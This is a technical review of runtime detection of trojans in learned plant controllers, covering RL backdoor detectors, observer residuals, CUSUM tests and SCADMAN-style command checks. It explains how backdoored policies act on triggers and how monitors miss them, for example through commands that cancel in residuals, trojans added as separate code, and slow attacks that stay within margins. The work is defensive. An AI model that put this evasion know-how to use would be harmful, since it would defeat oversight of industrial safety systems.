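The drift score amounts to a GLR test with a one-reading window, summed over the options as if they were independent. It is a marginal score because μ_k and σ_k do not depend on the state. If demand rises and the controller correctly gives the fast speed a probability of 0.90, with 0.02 for off and 0.08 for slow, the score is 149, higher than the trojan's. Including busy periods in the clean runs would increase σ_k and lower both scores.

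To judge a whole run, the method adds a second measure, the tail statistic. It fits a smooth density curve to the drift scores of clean runs and sets a threshold so that 5% of those scores have a density below it. The tail statistic is the share of steps in the new run whose drift scores have a density below this threshold. Unlike an upper limit on the scores, it also counts unusually small ones. The method expresses the run's average drift score and tail statistic in standard deviations from their clean averages, adds the two, and divides by √2. It flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so by design it also flags about one clean run in twenty.

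On four Atari games, this detector separated clean from trojaned runs with an AUC above 0.90, which is good evidence that the trojans in these games change the command distribution. The result doesn't show how quickly the detector could catch a trojan, because the detection score is available only after the run ends and the main text doesn't include the delay between trigger and detection.

#### Correcting the commands

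A simpler rule compares each step's drift score with the 95th percentile of clean scores while the policy is running. While the last five scores all exceed this limit, the rule has a one-half probability at each step of replacing the policy's command with a reference command. The reference is the command that clean runs chose most often at the same step number.

Yu and colleagues measured how well this works by the average game score over 1,000 rounds:

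| Game | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

The correction recovered nearly all of the lost score. In Breakout the corrected score exceeded the original, so the correction was doing something other than restoring the original commands. Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to a regularising effect. The Breakout figure also comes from a favourable setting, since the method scored 518 at the 97th percentile and 509 at the 95th in a test of different quantiles. The difference barely affects the conclusion that the policy plays well again.

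Computation is no obstacle. Calibration took 19 minutes, and running 1,000 rounds with the correction took 16 minutes, compared with 14 minutes without it.

A game restarts from a similar position each time, so the usual command at step 300 is a reasonable guess at a good one. But a plant runs for months without restarting, and the usual valve opening 300 seconds after start-up is unrelated to the present outflow. The reference command for a plant would have to depend on the plant's state, which would again require a conditional model.

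Replacing half of the commands would also not be enough to protect the tank. With a 10-point excess, the first four malicious commands raise the level by 10 millimetres. Even if every replacement command is perfect, the level then rises at half the previous rate, and the tank overflows after a little over five minutes instead of 160 seconds. In the Atari tests, raising the replacement probability above one half helped little, presumably because an occasional bad move does little harm in a game.

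Yu and colleagues list continuous commands as future work, although some of their tests with two competing players used continuous actions. The drift score in their main method needs a probability for each of a fixed number of options, but a valve can take any position. An engineer could divide the valve's range into bands, but a trojan that shifted the opening by less than one band would then be hard to detect. They also leave to future work attackers who train a trojan to keep its drift score low.

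In a simulated sumo match between competing players, the clean policy's drift scores varied widely because the opponent kept changing its behaviour, while the trojaned policy's scores were abnormally concentrated. A test that looks only for larger deviations would miss a trojan that makes a controller's commands more regular, such as one that holds a valve still while demand changes. A conditional reference would catch that trojan as soon as the valve should have moved.

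### Scoring one command at a time

Guo and Huang propose a detector that outputs a decision at every step. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction, to 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps each. The model predicts an episode's final reward from its states and commands, but the detector discards the prediction and uses only the variance as its suspicion score. The variance is small where the training data contain many similar examples and large where they contain few.

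The model needs a complete episode as input, but a running monitor has only the steps observed so far. The detector therefore joins these steps to the later parts of many stored clean episodes, computes the variance for the current step in each combined episode, and averages the middle half of the results. This score uses the state and the command together, so it is closer to a conditional reference than the drift score is. But it cannot distinguish a strange command in an ordinary state from an ordinary command in a strange state, because both are far from the clean examples. A legitimate but rare plant condition would also score highly.

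For trojans the policy learned in training, the detector's average AUC was 0.856 on three Atari games and 0.859 on four two-player games. Against a newer attack on two of the Atari games, it caught 75% of triggered steps in one game and 80% in the other, and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal steps. At one reading a second, that false alarm rate would produce about 360 false alarms an hour.

A sequential test should help here. A flag that occurs in 75% of triggered steps and 10% of normal ones has a log-likelihood ratio of about 2.0, and a step without a flag has one of about −1.3. After activation the sum of these ratios rises by about 1.2 nats per step, so a CUSUM with a threshold of 11.4 would take about 10 steps to raise the alarm, with at most one false alarm a day on average. The calculation assumes that the flags are independent, but a rare plant condition that lasts for ten minutes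 would set off flags throughout and break that assumption. Guo and Huang's results are for single steps, without accumulation.

Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who knows about the detector. The attacker added noise to the policy's normal commands until the suspicion score matched its typical clean value, then tried to train a trojan that would issue those commands. When up to 40% of the training data contained the trigger, the policy did not learn the trojan. Above 40%, it learned the trojan but performed worse without the trigger, and its suspicion score rose well above normal. They conclude that an attacker cannot build a trojan that works, preserves normal performance and evades detection.

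That conclusion holds for trojans that a policy must learn. An attacker who adds the trojan as separate code can write the stealthy commands directly, without training. Guo and Huang's if-statement attack shows that this takes little work, but they did not combine it with the adaptive attack.

### Looking inside the network

Some detectors monitor the activations inside the network instead of the commands or the plant. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained a policy to cross a small grid while avoiding squares of lava. When the lava squares formed a cross, the trojaned policy walked into the lava. This trigger is a rare arrangement of ordinary objects, which makes it a better model of a plant trigger than a coloured patch on a screen.

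Vyas and colleagues recorded the activations (output values) of 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without the trigger, and computed the 2nd and 98th percentiles for each neuron. During a test episode, their detector counted activations outside these limits and flagged the episode if the count passed a threshold. It caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others.

The 92% that Vyas and colleagues report is the best result from nine pairs of percentiles, each of which they tried with 80 thresholds. An operator has no triggered episodes with which to choose the percentiles and threshold, so 92% is probably optimistic. The detector judges whole episodes, and Vyas and colleagues do not report a detection delay. They suggest tracking the activations over time as a next step. The method requires access to the network's internals, which a supplier may refuse, and a trojan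 in separate code would not change the main network's activations.

*TMT* (2026) applies the same idea to robot arms whose policy takes camera images and a written instruction as input. One trojan it tests redirects the arm to a different goal when a certain object is in view. Approaching an object, closing the gripper and opening it again are each normal commands, but in sequence they achieve the attacker's goal.

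The researchers compared this detector with ten others, including RND, which scores how unfamiliar the arm's own state is. When they fitted RND to clean runs from all the tasks, it caught 86% of the triggered runs and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones. When they fitted it to three tasks and tested it on seven others, it caught fewer than 1% of the triggered runs and wrongly flagged 37% of the clean ones. Its AUC in the second test was 0.189, so it usually gave a clean run on an unfamiliar task a higher score than a triggered run.

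The new detector uses the network's internal representation of its inputs and how that representation changes from layer to layer. On the unfamiliar tasks, it caught 83% of the triggered runs, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. In the runs it caught, the alarm came an average of 0.28 policy queries after the trigger. In a small trial on a real arm, with two tasks for fitting and two for testing, both the new detector and RND caught every triggered run without a false alarm.

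For a plant, the difference between the two fittings of RND matters more than which detector performed best, because RND went from useful to worse than useless when its clean data did not cover the conditions in which it had to work.

### Adding up the scores

None of the detectors above accumulates evidence as CUSUM does. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) combines an anomaly detector with CUSUM, though it looks for unfamiliar conditions instead of trojans. The detector, DEXTER, computes a large set of descriptive statistics from the last ten observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values, and uses them to produce an anomaly score. A version called DEXTER+C subtracts the average clean score from each new score, feeds the difference into a CUSUM, and stops the policy at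 the alarm. The paper sets the threshold so that about 1% of clean episodes would cause an alarm.

In the simplest test, random noise started to depend on its own previous values while its strength stayed the same. DEXTER+C detected this after 20 to 28 steps on average, while a CUSUM on the errors of a model that predicts the next state missed it in every episode. The prediction-error CUSUM did better on large, sudden changes. When the simulator added a large constant offset to the commands of a cart balancing a pole, which is close to what a crude trojan would do, the prediction-error CUSUM detected the change after 1.1 steps, compared with 53 for DEXTER+C. With a small offset, the prediction-error CUSUM missed the change and DEXTER+C detected it after 44 steps.

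DEXTER+C took about as long to detect the large offset as the small one, which is odd because a larger offset provides more evidence and should shorten the delay. On a simulated robot arm, it often failed altogether when the noise pattern changed. DEXTER monitors only the observations, so it would detect a malicious command through the command's consequences.

DEXTER+C's threshold would not work in a plant that runs continuously. Because the method subtracts only the average score, its sum lacks the downward pull of a standard CUSUM and wanders upwards by chance. For episodes of 200 steps, a threshold that 1% of clean episodes exceed would produce a false alarm roughly every 1,300 to 1,600 steps if the detector never restarted, or less than half an hour at one reading a second. Subtracting a little more than the average at each step would fix this, but the detector would respond more slowly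 to small changes.

### CUSUM in a controlled comparison

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, provide the most direct comparison of CUSUM with other detectors on a learned controller. The controller lands a simulated spacecraft by reading eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and firing the left, main or right engine or none. The team fitted eight detectors to 30 clean flights, then ran 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault, introducing the fault at step 166 of 500. The faults were sensor faults, a stuck engine and changes in the physics. None was a trojan, and the controller stayed the same throughout.

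The team compared each faulty step with the same step of a clean flight, so that a detector couldn't score well just because its values drift upwards during any flight. The table gives averages over the nine faults for four of the detectors. The false alarm column shows the share of clean steps a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay column uses each detector's own threshold and counts a missed fault as 334 steps, the time left in the flight.

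| Detector | AUC | False alarms | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a model that predicts the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Descriptive statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density of the readings | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

CUSUM had the lowest AUC of all eight detectors and was no better than guessing on average. Its delay ranged from 5.6 to 314 steps, depending on the fault. It was the fastest detector, at 146 steps, for a fault that changed the physics only while the main engine was firing. But its AUC on that fault was 0.470, so its scores were no higher in faulty flights than in clean ones, and the early alarms were probably due to chance.

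Mittag and colleagues had expected CUSUM to do best on a fault that grows gradually, because it is designed for lasting changes. On that fault, the prediction model had the highest AUC (0.869), and the descriptive statistics raised the earliest alarm, after 81 steps.

CUSUM probably performed poorly in this benchmark because it measured every reading against a constant normal average, which a spacecraft that descends, brakes and comes to rest does not have. The sum therefore grows during normal phases of the flight. Even in flights without a fault, CUSUM's scores tended to be higher in the later part than in the earlier part, with an AUC of 0.637 between the two. The benchmark therefore shows how much performance CUSUM loses when its model of normal operation is wrong. Applying CUSUM to the prediction model's errors would have given it a better-centred input, but this was not among the eight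 detectors.

The prediction model's delay is long for a different reason. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest error it had made on clean data, so faults raised its errors without pushing them past the threshold. Accumulating those errors would be the natural way to shorten the delay.

The stuck-engine fault shows why it matters which signals the detectors receive. The simulator recorded both the command that the policy sent and the command that the engine executed, but the detectors received only the first. The density detector still reached an AUC of 0.919, with a delay of 45 steps, because the spacecraft soon flew into unusual states. Comparing the two commands would have revealed the fault at the first step where they differed. In a plant, comparing the controller's output with the valve's reported position would expose a trojan like that of Younesi and colleagues, but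 not one inside the policy, because both records would then show the malicious command.

### From games to valves and pumps

The results on trojans in separate code should carry over to plant controllers most easily, because they depend on where the trojan sits in the software and not on the task. A monitor that reads the command at the actuator could detect both kinds of trojan, while one that probes the network could detect only trojans inside the network. The drift score could work fairly directly on pumps that a controller switches between fixed speeds, if it accounts for the plant's state.

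The detection rates are less likely to carry over. In a game with four or six options, a malicious command is a completely different choice, and the trojans in Breakout cut the score by more than 90%. A trojan in the tank could add 2 points of opening, no more than the normal scatter, and still cause an overflow in about 13 minutes. The nearest evidence on small changes comes from Mittag and colleagues, who varied the strength of one change in the physics. The prediction model's AUC was 0.927 for a strong change and 0.608 for a weak one. A sequential test helps most with weak changes, but neither BehaviorGuard nor Guo and Huang's detector has been tested on a trojan that changes commands so little.

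The delays in these tests also can't be applied directly to the tank, because a step in the tests is a frame of a game or a movement of a robot. A delay of 50 steps would last 50 seconds in the tank if the detector worked equally well there, but nobody has measured whether it does.

The remaining difference is in the clean data. Guo and Huang's 20,000 episodes amount to up to 4 million steps, or 46 days of plant operation at one reading a second. Yokkaichi has run its learned controller for far longer. But a reference fitted to 46 days of spring data would be in the same position in its first cold week as RND on an unfamiliar task. Older records of manual operation would cover more seasons, but they show the operators' choices, which differ from the controller's commands even when no trojan is present.

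## What does the plant's response reveal that the commands do not?

The detectors in the previous section need a record of how the controller normally behaves, and that record may not cover the next cold week. The plant's response to a command changes much less because it depends on physics. A litre of liquid raises the example tank's level by half a millimetre in any season, whichever controller admitted it. In physics-based detection, a model predicts the next measurement from the present state and the command, a monitor subtracts the prediction from the sensor's reading, and a sequential test checks the residual for a change.

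### The model and its observer

Control engineers usually start from a linear model:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + E·d(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C·x(k) + v(k)

The state x holds the quantities that describe the plant at second k, such as levels and temperatures. The command is u, the measured load is d, and the sensor readings are y. The matrices A, B and E describe how the next state depends on the present state, the command and the load, and C selects the quantities that have sensors. The terms w and v are random disturbances and sensor noise. For the tank, x is the level in millimetres. If u is the excess opening, which already allows for the outflow, the model reduces to x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.25·u(k) + w(k).

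The monitor has only noisy readings of x, so it runs an observer. This is a copy of the model that receives the same commands and loads as the plant and moves a little towards each new reading:

r(k) = y(k) − C·x̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = A·x̂(k) + B·u(k) + E·d(k) + L·r(k)

Here x̂ is the estimated state, r is the residual, and the gain L sets how far the estimate moves. The Kalman filter is the observer whose gain minimizes the estimation error for the given noise. If the noise in the tank's level sensor has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre and disturbances move the level by about 0.22 millimetres a second, the best gain is about 0.2, and the residual has a standard deviation of about 1.1 millimetres.

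*Application of the unified control and detection framework* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard test on this residual. The test squares the residual, divides by the variance, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a limit that depends on the permitted rate of false alarms. Because it applies a fixed limit to single readings, it detects small shifts poorly. A CUSUM can use the same residual, and the Kalman filter suits a CUSUM well because its consecutive residuals are independent if the model and the noise are as assumed.

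### A command that the plant carries out

The observer has a serious weakness against trojans, which appears when the observer's equation is subtracted from the plant's. The estimation error e = x − x̂ then follows

e(k+1) = (A − L·C)·e(k) + w(k) − L·v(k)

r(k) = C·e(k) + v(k)

The term B·u(k) appears in both equations, so it cancels. The residual depends on disturbances and sensor noise but not on the command, however large or harmful it is.

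Suppose the tank's level and the observer's estimate are both 800 millimetres. In a second with no excess opening, the observer predicts 800, noise puts the reading at 800.4, and the residual is 0.4. If a trojan adds 10 points of excess opening, the observer predicts 802.5, the same noise puts the reading at 802.9, and the residual is still 0.4. After two minutes the level is 300 millimetres too high, but the residual still scatters around zero.

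Ding and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear plants without noise. An attack goes undetected by every observer of this type if and only if the commands and readings that reach the monitor fit the plant's model. They call such attacks kernel attacks. The intruders they consider alter signals between controller and plant and must know the plant's dynamics to keep the altered signals consistent. A trojan doesn't need this knowledge because the plant carries out the logged command. A better model makes the residual smaller but doesn't help detect the trojan, because the command still cancels.

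### When the residual does respond

The cancellation fails if the valve's opening differs from the logged command. If the valve opens *a* points further than the logged command, the term B·*a* stays in the error equation and the tank's residual climbs towards 1.25·*a* millimetres. With a discrepancy of 10 points, the residual climbs towards 12.5 millimetres and passes five standard deviations in about three seconds. A sticking valve would have this effect. So would the trojan of Younesi and colleagues, which multiplies the controller's output, if the monitor logged the output before the multiplication. If the monitor logged the signal at the actuator, the trojan would not change the residual.

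The cancellation also fails if the trojan drives the plant outside the range where the model is accurate. Suppose the tank's valve passes less liquid per point when it is nearly open. If a trojan adds 50 points, the model predicts that the level will rise 12.5 millimetres a second, while the real level might rise by 10. The residual then settles near −12.5 millimetres. But a legitimate surge in demand that opened the valve as far would produce a similar residual, and a trojan that stays within the usual range produces no such residual.

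The residual responds most sharply when an intruder sets off the trojan by falsifying a sensor. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, a 2017 paper on how far such attacks can push a plant, includes the false amount added to the reading as a separate term in the residual. If an intruder adds 50 millimetres to the tank's level reading, the residual jumps by 50 millimetres in the same second. It then fades to about 5 millimetres after ten seconds, because the observer moves towards the false reading. If the false amount instead grows by 0.1 millimetres a second, the residual shifts by only half a millimetre, though a CUSUM tuned to that shift would still raise the alarm in about two minutes. A trigger that the plant reaches by itself involves no false reading, so it leaves the residual unchanged.

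Experiments on industrial attacks provide limited evidence about trojans. The four-tank tests in OT-DETECT, for example, all involved falsified sensor readings, so they show that a CUSUM can detect that kind of attack through the residual, but not that it would detect a trojan whose commands the plant carries out.

### Predicting the response without the commands

The remedy is a prediction that does not use the suspect controller's commands. The monitor simulates a whole control loop, consisting of the plant model and a trusted controller, and gives it only the set point and the measured load:

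x_m(k+1) = A·x_m(k) + B·u_m(k) + E·d(k)

Here u_m is the command that the trusted controller issues in the simulated state x_m. Subtracting this from the plant's equation gives the difference ε = x − x_m:

ε(k+1) = A·ε(k) + B·(u(k) − u_m(k)) + w(k)

The suspect command u no longer cancels out of the difference between the measured and simulated outputs, y − C·x_m, which is the closed-loop residual. In the tank, the simulated level stays at 800 millimetres, so a 10-point excess makes the residual grow by 2.5 millimetres a second. Ding and colleagues also compare the real command with the simulated one. They show that, in a linear loop without noise, the two comparisons together expose every injected attack except a few very special signals.

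The closed-loop residual is noisier than the observer's because the simulated loop, unlike the observer, does not correct itself after every reading. Every disturbance therefore stays in the residual until the real controller has removed it. If the tank's controller takes about a minute to correct a level error, its 2-point scatter and the disturbances together make the level wander with a standard deviation of about 3 millimetres. Sensor noise raises the residual's standard deviation to about 3.2 millimetres, nearly three times the observer's. The residual's values are also correlated over about a minute, so the formula h = ln(G) no longer guarantees a false alarm rate, and the operator has to set the threshold from a record of normal operation.

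The method also requires more modelling. Small errors in a one-step prediction can accumulate when the simulation runs for days, and an unmetered load appears in the residual as if a trojan had caused it. The simulation also needs a trusted controller that behaves like the learned one. A copy of the learned controller would contain the same trojan, and a different controller would respond differently to every change in demand.

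Fitting the model to plant logs is also difficult because a controller chose the logged commands. If the tank's valve always opens exactly as the outflow rises, the level barely moves, and a fit that uses only the valve and the level may wrongly estimate that the valve has no effect. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) lists this closed-loop identification error as one of three ways a neural network trained offline fails inside a control loop. In its simulations of a nonlinear oscillator, networks that kept learning within bounds diverged less from the intended path than networks with fixed weights. But a monitor's model that kept learning could come to include a slow trojan's effects in normal operation.

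Most of this effort is unnecessary for the tank. The simulated level equals the set point, so the residual is the level minus 800 millimetres, and an ordinary high-level alarm is a crude test on that residual. The full simulation is worthwhile in a plant where set points and loads change often and the response takes a long time to settle.

Neither residual covers quantities without sensors. In some plants, a malicious command can change an unmeasured level while the measured ones stay normal, which control engineers call a zero-dynamics attack. In *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior*, Behnia, Talebi and Abdollahi (2025) therefore use the plant's actual command minus the simulated loop's command as the residual. They report that the method works on a simulated four-tank system without an accurate dynamical model, but it still needs a controller for the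 simulated loop.

### SCADMAN: the controllers' programs as the reference

In *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, Adepu, Brasser and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea on real equipment. Their system, SCADMAN, monitors programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run a plant's ordinary control programs. It merges all the controllers' programs into one and runs it on a separate computer alongside a simple physical model. For a water tank, the model calculates the new level by adding inflow minus outflow to the last level.

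In each cycle, SCADMAN uses data from the previous cycle to predict the current sensor readings and raises an alarm if the real ones lie outside the expected range. This check resembles an observer's residual. SCADMAN then runs the merged program on the accepted readings and checks whether the real controllers issued the same commands. This catches a malicious command that the plant carries out, since the operator's own copy of the program would not have issued it.

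The testbed was a six-stage water treatment plant that produces about 5 gallons a minute and has six controllers and 68 sensors and actuators. The data contained 496,800 records from seven days. SCADMAN detected all 36 attacks, which came from outside the study and followed attack models from earlier work by Adepu and others. It also detected attacks that replay old sensor readings to hide what is happening. The evaluation does not report the delay between attack and alarm.

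Before refinement, the false positive rate was 0.36%, which would be about 13 false flags an hour at one record a second. These arose because a real pump or valve sometimes switched one cycle earlier or later than the simulated one. For example, if a pump starts when a level falls below 500 millimetres, and the real reading is 499 while the simulated one is 501, only the real pump starts and the monitor finds a mismatch.

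Adepu and colleagues removed these errors by running the program several times whenever a decision depends on a sensor reading, using the reading itself, the reading plus a margin and the reading minus that margin. SCADMAN accepts any command that one of the runs produces, so in the example both "on" and "off" would pass. With a tolerance of 5 millimetres for tank levels, no false positives remained. The tolerance came from earlier work, but the team confirmed it on the same data, so the result somewhat favours the method. Seven days without a false alarm would also be too short to rule out a true rate of two a week.

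A slow attack could stay within the margin and still push the plant a little in every cycle, because SCADMAN takes each accepted reading as the starting point for the next prediction. Adepu and colleagues rely on the safety limits in the controllers' programs to stop such an attack before it does harm.

SCADMAN works because the operator writes the control programs and keeps clean copies. The operator of a learned controller may have only the file that the supplier delivered. If someone tampered with the controller after delivery, the monitor could detect the change by running the original file and comparing commands. If the trojan was already in the file, the monitor's copy would issue the same malicious command at the same time, so the comparison would find nothing. The check on the readings would also find nothing, because the plant carried out the command.

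*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, 2026) uses data from the same testbed but replaces the hand-built model with a linear one estimated from that data. A Kalman filter supplies the residuals, and the detector computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their current and normal distributions. The divergence responds to changes in how the residuals vary together as well as to shifts in their averages. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, was 0.832 on this testbed and 0.615 on a second one, WADI. A method that works on one plant may therefore do much worse on another.

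### Monitors for neural-network controllers

Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, built an observer for a control loop in which a neural network issues the commands. The observer computes upper and lower bounds for the state instead of a single estimate. At each step it calculates the highest and lowest command the network could issue over the possible range of its inputs, and uses these bounds to predict the range of the next measurement. A command or measurement outside its range indicates a fault. If the disturbances and noise stay within their assumed limits, the method never raises a false alarm.

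The test case was a simulated car that follows another at a safe distance, controlled by a network with ten neurons in each hidden layer. Solving the optimisation problems took 0.006 seconds on average, well within the 0.1 seconds between steps. When a small oscillating fault altered the actuator command, these exact bounds exposed it, while looser bounds that were faster to compute missed it. Lan and colleagues then falsified the lead car's transmitted position by up to 5 metres and, in another run, its transmitted speed by up to 1 metre a second. In both cases the command stayed within its bounds but the measured distance between the cars did not, so only the check on the response caught the faults.

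This design would not catch a trojan inside the network, because the command bounds come from the network's own weights. When the trigger appears, the malicious command is what those weights produce for that input, so it lies within the bounds, and the predicted range of the response follows it, as in the ordinary observer. The method would catch a trojan that changes the command after the network, if the change exceeded the width of the bounds. Narrower bounds would catch smaller changes. In *Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026), a learned correction to the plant model narrowed such bounds more than tenfold in simulation, although the system there had no neural controller.

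A different kind of monitor checks whether a command is safe, whatever the reason for it. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives its checks from a mathematically verified set of permitted actions, and they can be applied to a neural network without access to its weights. For the tank, such a rule might permit any opening that leaves time to close the valve before the liquid reaches 1.2 metres. It would stop a trojan without needing a record of normal commands. But if the valve takes 10 seconds to close, a 10-point excess would break the rule only after 150 of the 160 seconds had passed.

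*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks further ahead. A certificate is a function that proves a controller safe if the function meets certain conditions, and the monitor verifies those conditions during operation for the region the plant is about to enter. In principle, it could find a trigger just before the plant reaches it. All such checks need truthful measurements. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned control in radio networks, examines when a monitor can still evaluate its safety condition if someone falsifies the measurements.

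### Running the tests together

Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, pair an observer of the plant with an observer of the controller, a twin that predicts the controller's command from the plant's true output. In a simulated drone, a fault in the plant raised only the plant observer's alarm, and an attack that altered the command and hid its effect in the readings raised only the controller observer's alarm. Two simultaneous problems usually raised both alarms, but an attack that replayed old readings hid a simultaneous fault.

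Xue and colleagues also prove that no signal added to the commands and readings can evade both detectors. The proof assumes a linear loop without noise and a known controller. Detecting a trojan also requires a twin that does not contain it. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, similarly conclude that a residual on the command side detects attacks better than one on the output side. Both papers share authors and theory with the work of Ding and colleagues, so they do not confirm it independently.

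The table shows how the three residuals respond in the tank, assuming the operator has a clean reference for the commands and a trusted controller for the simulated loop.

| Event | Command residual | Observer residual | Closed-loop residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trojan opens the valve too far | Shifts at once | Unchanged | Grows with the level |
| The valve opens further than the logged command | Unchanged at first | Shifts within seconds | Grows until the controller corrects it |
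| An intruder falsifies the level to set off the trojan | Shifts at activation | Jumps, then fades | Jumps |
| The trojan is active and an intruder keeps the level reading normal | Shifts at once | Shifts within seconds | Unchanged |

In the last case, the observer predicts a rising level because the command log shows that the valve is open, but the reported level stays at 800 millimetres. The residual therefore moves towards −12.5 millimetres. An intruder who falsifies the level reading to avoid a high-level alarm makes the trojan's effect visible in the residual, unless they also falsify the command log.

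#### Sharing the false alarms

Every extra detector adds its own false alarms, so the operator has to divide the permitted total between them. If two CUSUMs run side by side and either can raise the alarm, a threshold of ln(2G) for each keeps the mean time between false alarms at G readings or more. The earlier argument applies, now with two sums. Each detector's R grows by 1 per reading on average, so the two together grow by 2, and either one takes at least e^h/2 readings on average to reach e^h. The two residuals may depend on each other within the same second, as long as neither depends on past readings. For one false alarm a day, the threshold rises from 11.4 to 12.1, which delays the detection of a 1σ shift by only about 1.4 seconds.

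Adding the evidence from both streams into one CUSUM is riskier. If a trojan shifts the command residual by 1σ and the plant carries out the command, the command stream adds 0.5 nats per reading. If the test also assumes a 1σ shift in the observer residual, that stream subtracts 0.5 nats per reading, because that residual doesn't shift. The total then has no upward trend, and an alarm occurs only by chance. Requiring both detectors to agree would be worse still, since the observer's detector would block every alarm about a command that the plant carries out.

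The commands and the closed-loop residual complement each other in a different way, because the tank adds up excess opening just as a CUSUM adds up evidence. Each detector in the table below is allowed one false alarm every two days. The first is a CUSUM on the excess opening, tuned to a 2-point shift, and the second is a fixed limit of 14 millimetres on the closed-loop residual. The trojan holds its excess opening without correcting the level.

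| Excess opening | CUSUM on commands | Limit on the level | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 s | 6 s | 160 s |
| 2 points | 24 s | 28 s | 13 min |
| 0.2 points | 34 h | 5 min | 2.2 h |

For the 0.2-point trojan, the level crosses its limit two hours before the overflow, while the CUSUM would raise its alarm more than a day after it. A command reference that took the level into account would also do better.

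In plants that respond slowly, the operator should give most of the false alarm budget to the test on the commands. If a column's temperature takes three minutes to react to a valve, a test on the response can't raise an alarm in that time. Compared with using the whole budget, a 90% share raises the command test's threshold by only 0.1 nats, while the remaining 10% raises the response test's threshold by 2.3 nats.

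## How many false alarms does normal load variation cause?

The thresholds calculated so far guarantee their false alarm rates only if normal readings are independent and always follow the same distribution. Working plants meet neither condition because demand, set points, feed and weather keep changing, and the commands and the plant's responses change with them.

Suppose the monitor on the example tank reads the outflow from the plant's data archive, which stores a ten-second running average. Users suddenly draw more liquid, and a controller without a trojan correctly opens the valve by 10 points. The archived outflow takes ten seconds to catch up, so the residual is 9 points of excess opening in the first second, 8 in the next, and so on. A CUSUM tuned to a 1σ shift adds 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5 nats, and raises a false alarm in the fourth second, when the total passes the threshold of 11.4.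 A trojan that added 10 points would trigger the alarm about a second earlier.

Other changes look just as suspicious. When an operator raises the tank's target from 800 to 850 millimetres, the controller has to let in extra liquid, for example by opening the valve 10 points more than usual for 20 seconds. During start-up the tank fills from empty, so there is no steady state to compare it with. If a laboratory analyses a column's feed only every few hours, the steam valve may move because of a feed change that isn't recorded until much later. Weather also disturbs some processes, as it did the column at Yokkaichi, and the controller has to compensate.

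### Readings that resemble their neighbours

Load changes also last, so demand that is high in one second is almost certainly high in the next. The plant's inertia and the controller's slow corrections make successive residuals alike too. Suppose that the scatter is still 2 points, but each of the tank's residuals has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, and readings k seconds apart have a correlation of 0.9^k. The variance of a long sum of readings is then 19 times what it would be if the readings were independent. This factor is 1 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …), where the series adds up to 9.

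The long-run variance matters for CUSUM because CUSUM is a running sum. In normal operation, the chance that the sum climbs to a height h shrinks exponentially with h divided by this variance. With the threshold left at 11.4, I roughly estimate a false alarm about every two minutes, instead of less than one a day. To restore the intended rate, the operator has to raise the threshold about 19-fold, to 216. A 1σ shift still adds 0.5 nats a second on average, so the alarm takes about 7 minutes instead of 23 seconds. The delay grows by about the same factor for any lasting shift that is too small to detect without averaging over many readings.

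Rules that require several unusual readings in a row have the same weakness. For example, BehaviorGuard's correction starts only after five consecutive scores above a limit that 5% of normal scores exceed. If the scores were independent, this would happen on 0.05⁵ of steps, or about 0.03 steps a day at one step a second. If each exceedance is followed by another with probability 0.8, it happens on 0.05 × 0.8⁴ of steps, or about 1,770 steps a day. These steps fall into roughly 350 episodes, about one every four minutes.

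### Putting the load into the model

One remedy is to include the load in the reference, as the tank's excess opening does by subtracting the opening that the outflow requires. This works only as well as the plant measures the load. If the outflow meter reads 1% low when the valve is at 40%, the reference predicts 39.6%, and the residual has a lasting shift of 0.4 points, or 0.2σ. For a CUSUM tuned to 1σ with a threshold of 11.4, this shortens the mean time between false alarms from about a week to about three hours, even with independent readings. (The formula gives only a day instead of a week, but it is conservative.) The meter's error grows with the flow, so the false alarms would cluster in periods of high flow.

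*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) addresses this kind of uncertainty by looking for the test with the smallest worst-case delay over a set of possible distributions, while keeping the false alarm limit for all of them. For the tank, the operator could allow the normal average to lie anywhere up to 0.2σ and tune the CUSUM to distinguish 0.2σ from 1σ. The false alarm limit then holds for the faulty meter. The information per reading falls from 0.5 to 0.32 nats, and the delay for a 1σ trojan rises from 23 to 36 seconds. Small trojans also become harder to detect, since a shift must now exceed 0.6σ before the sum rises on average.

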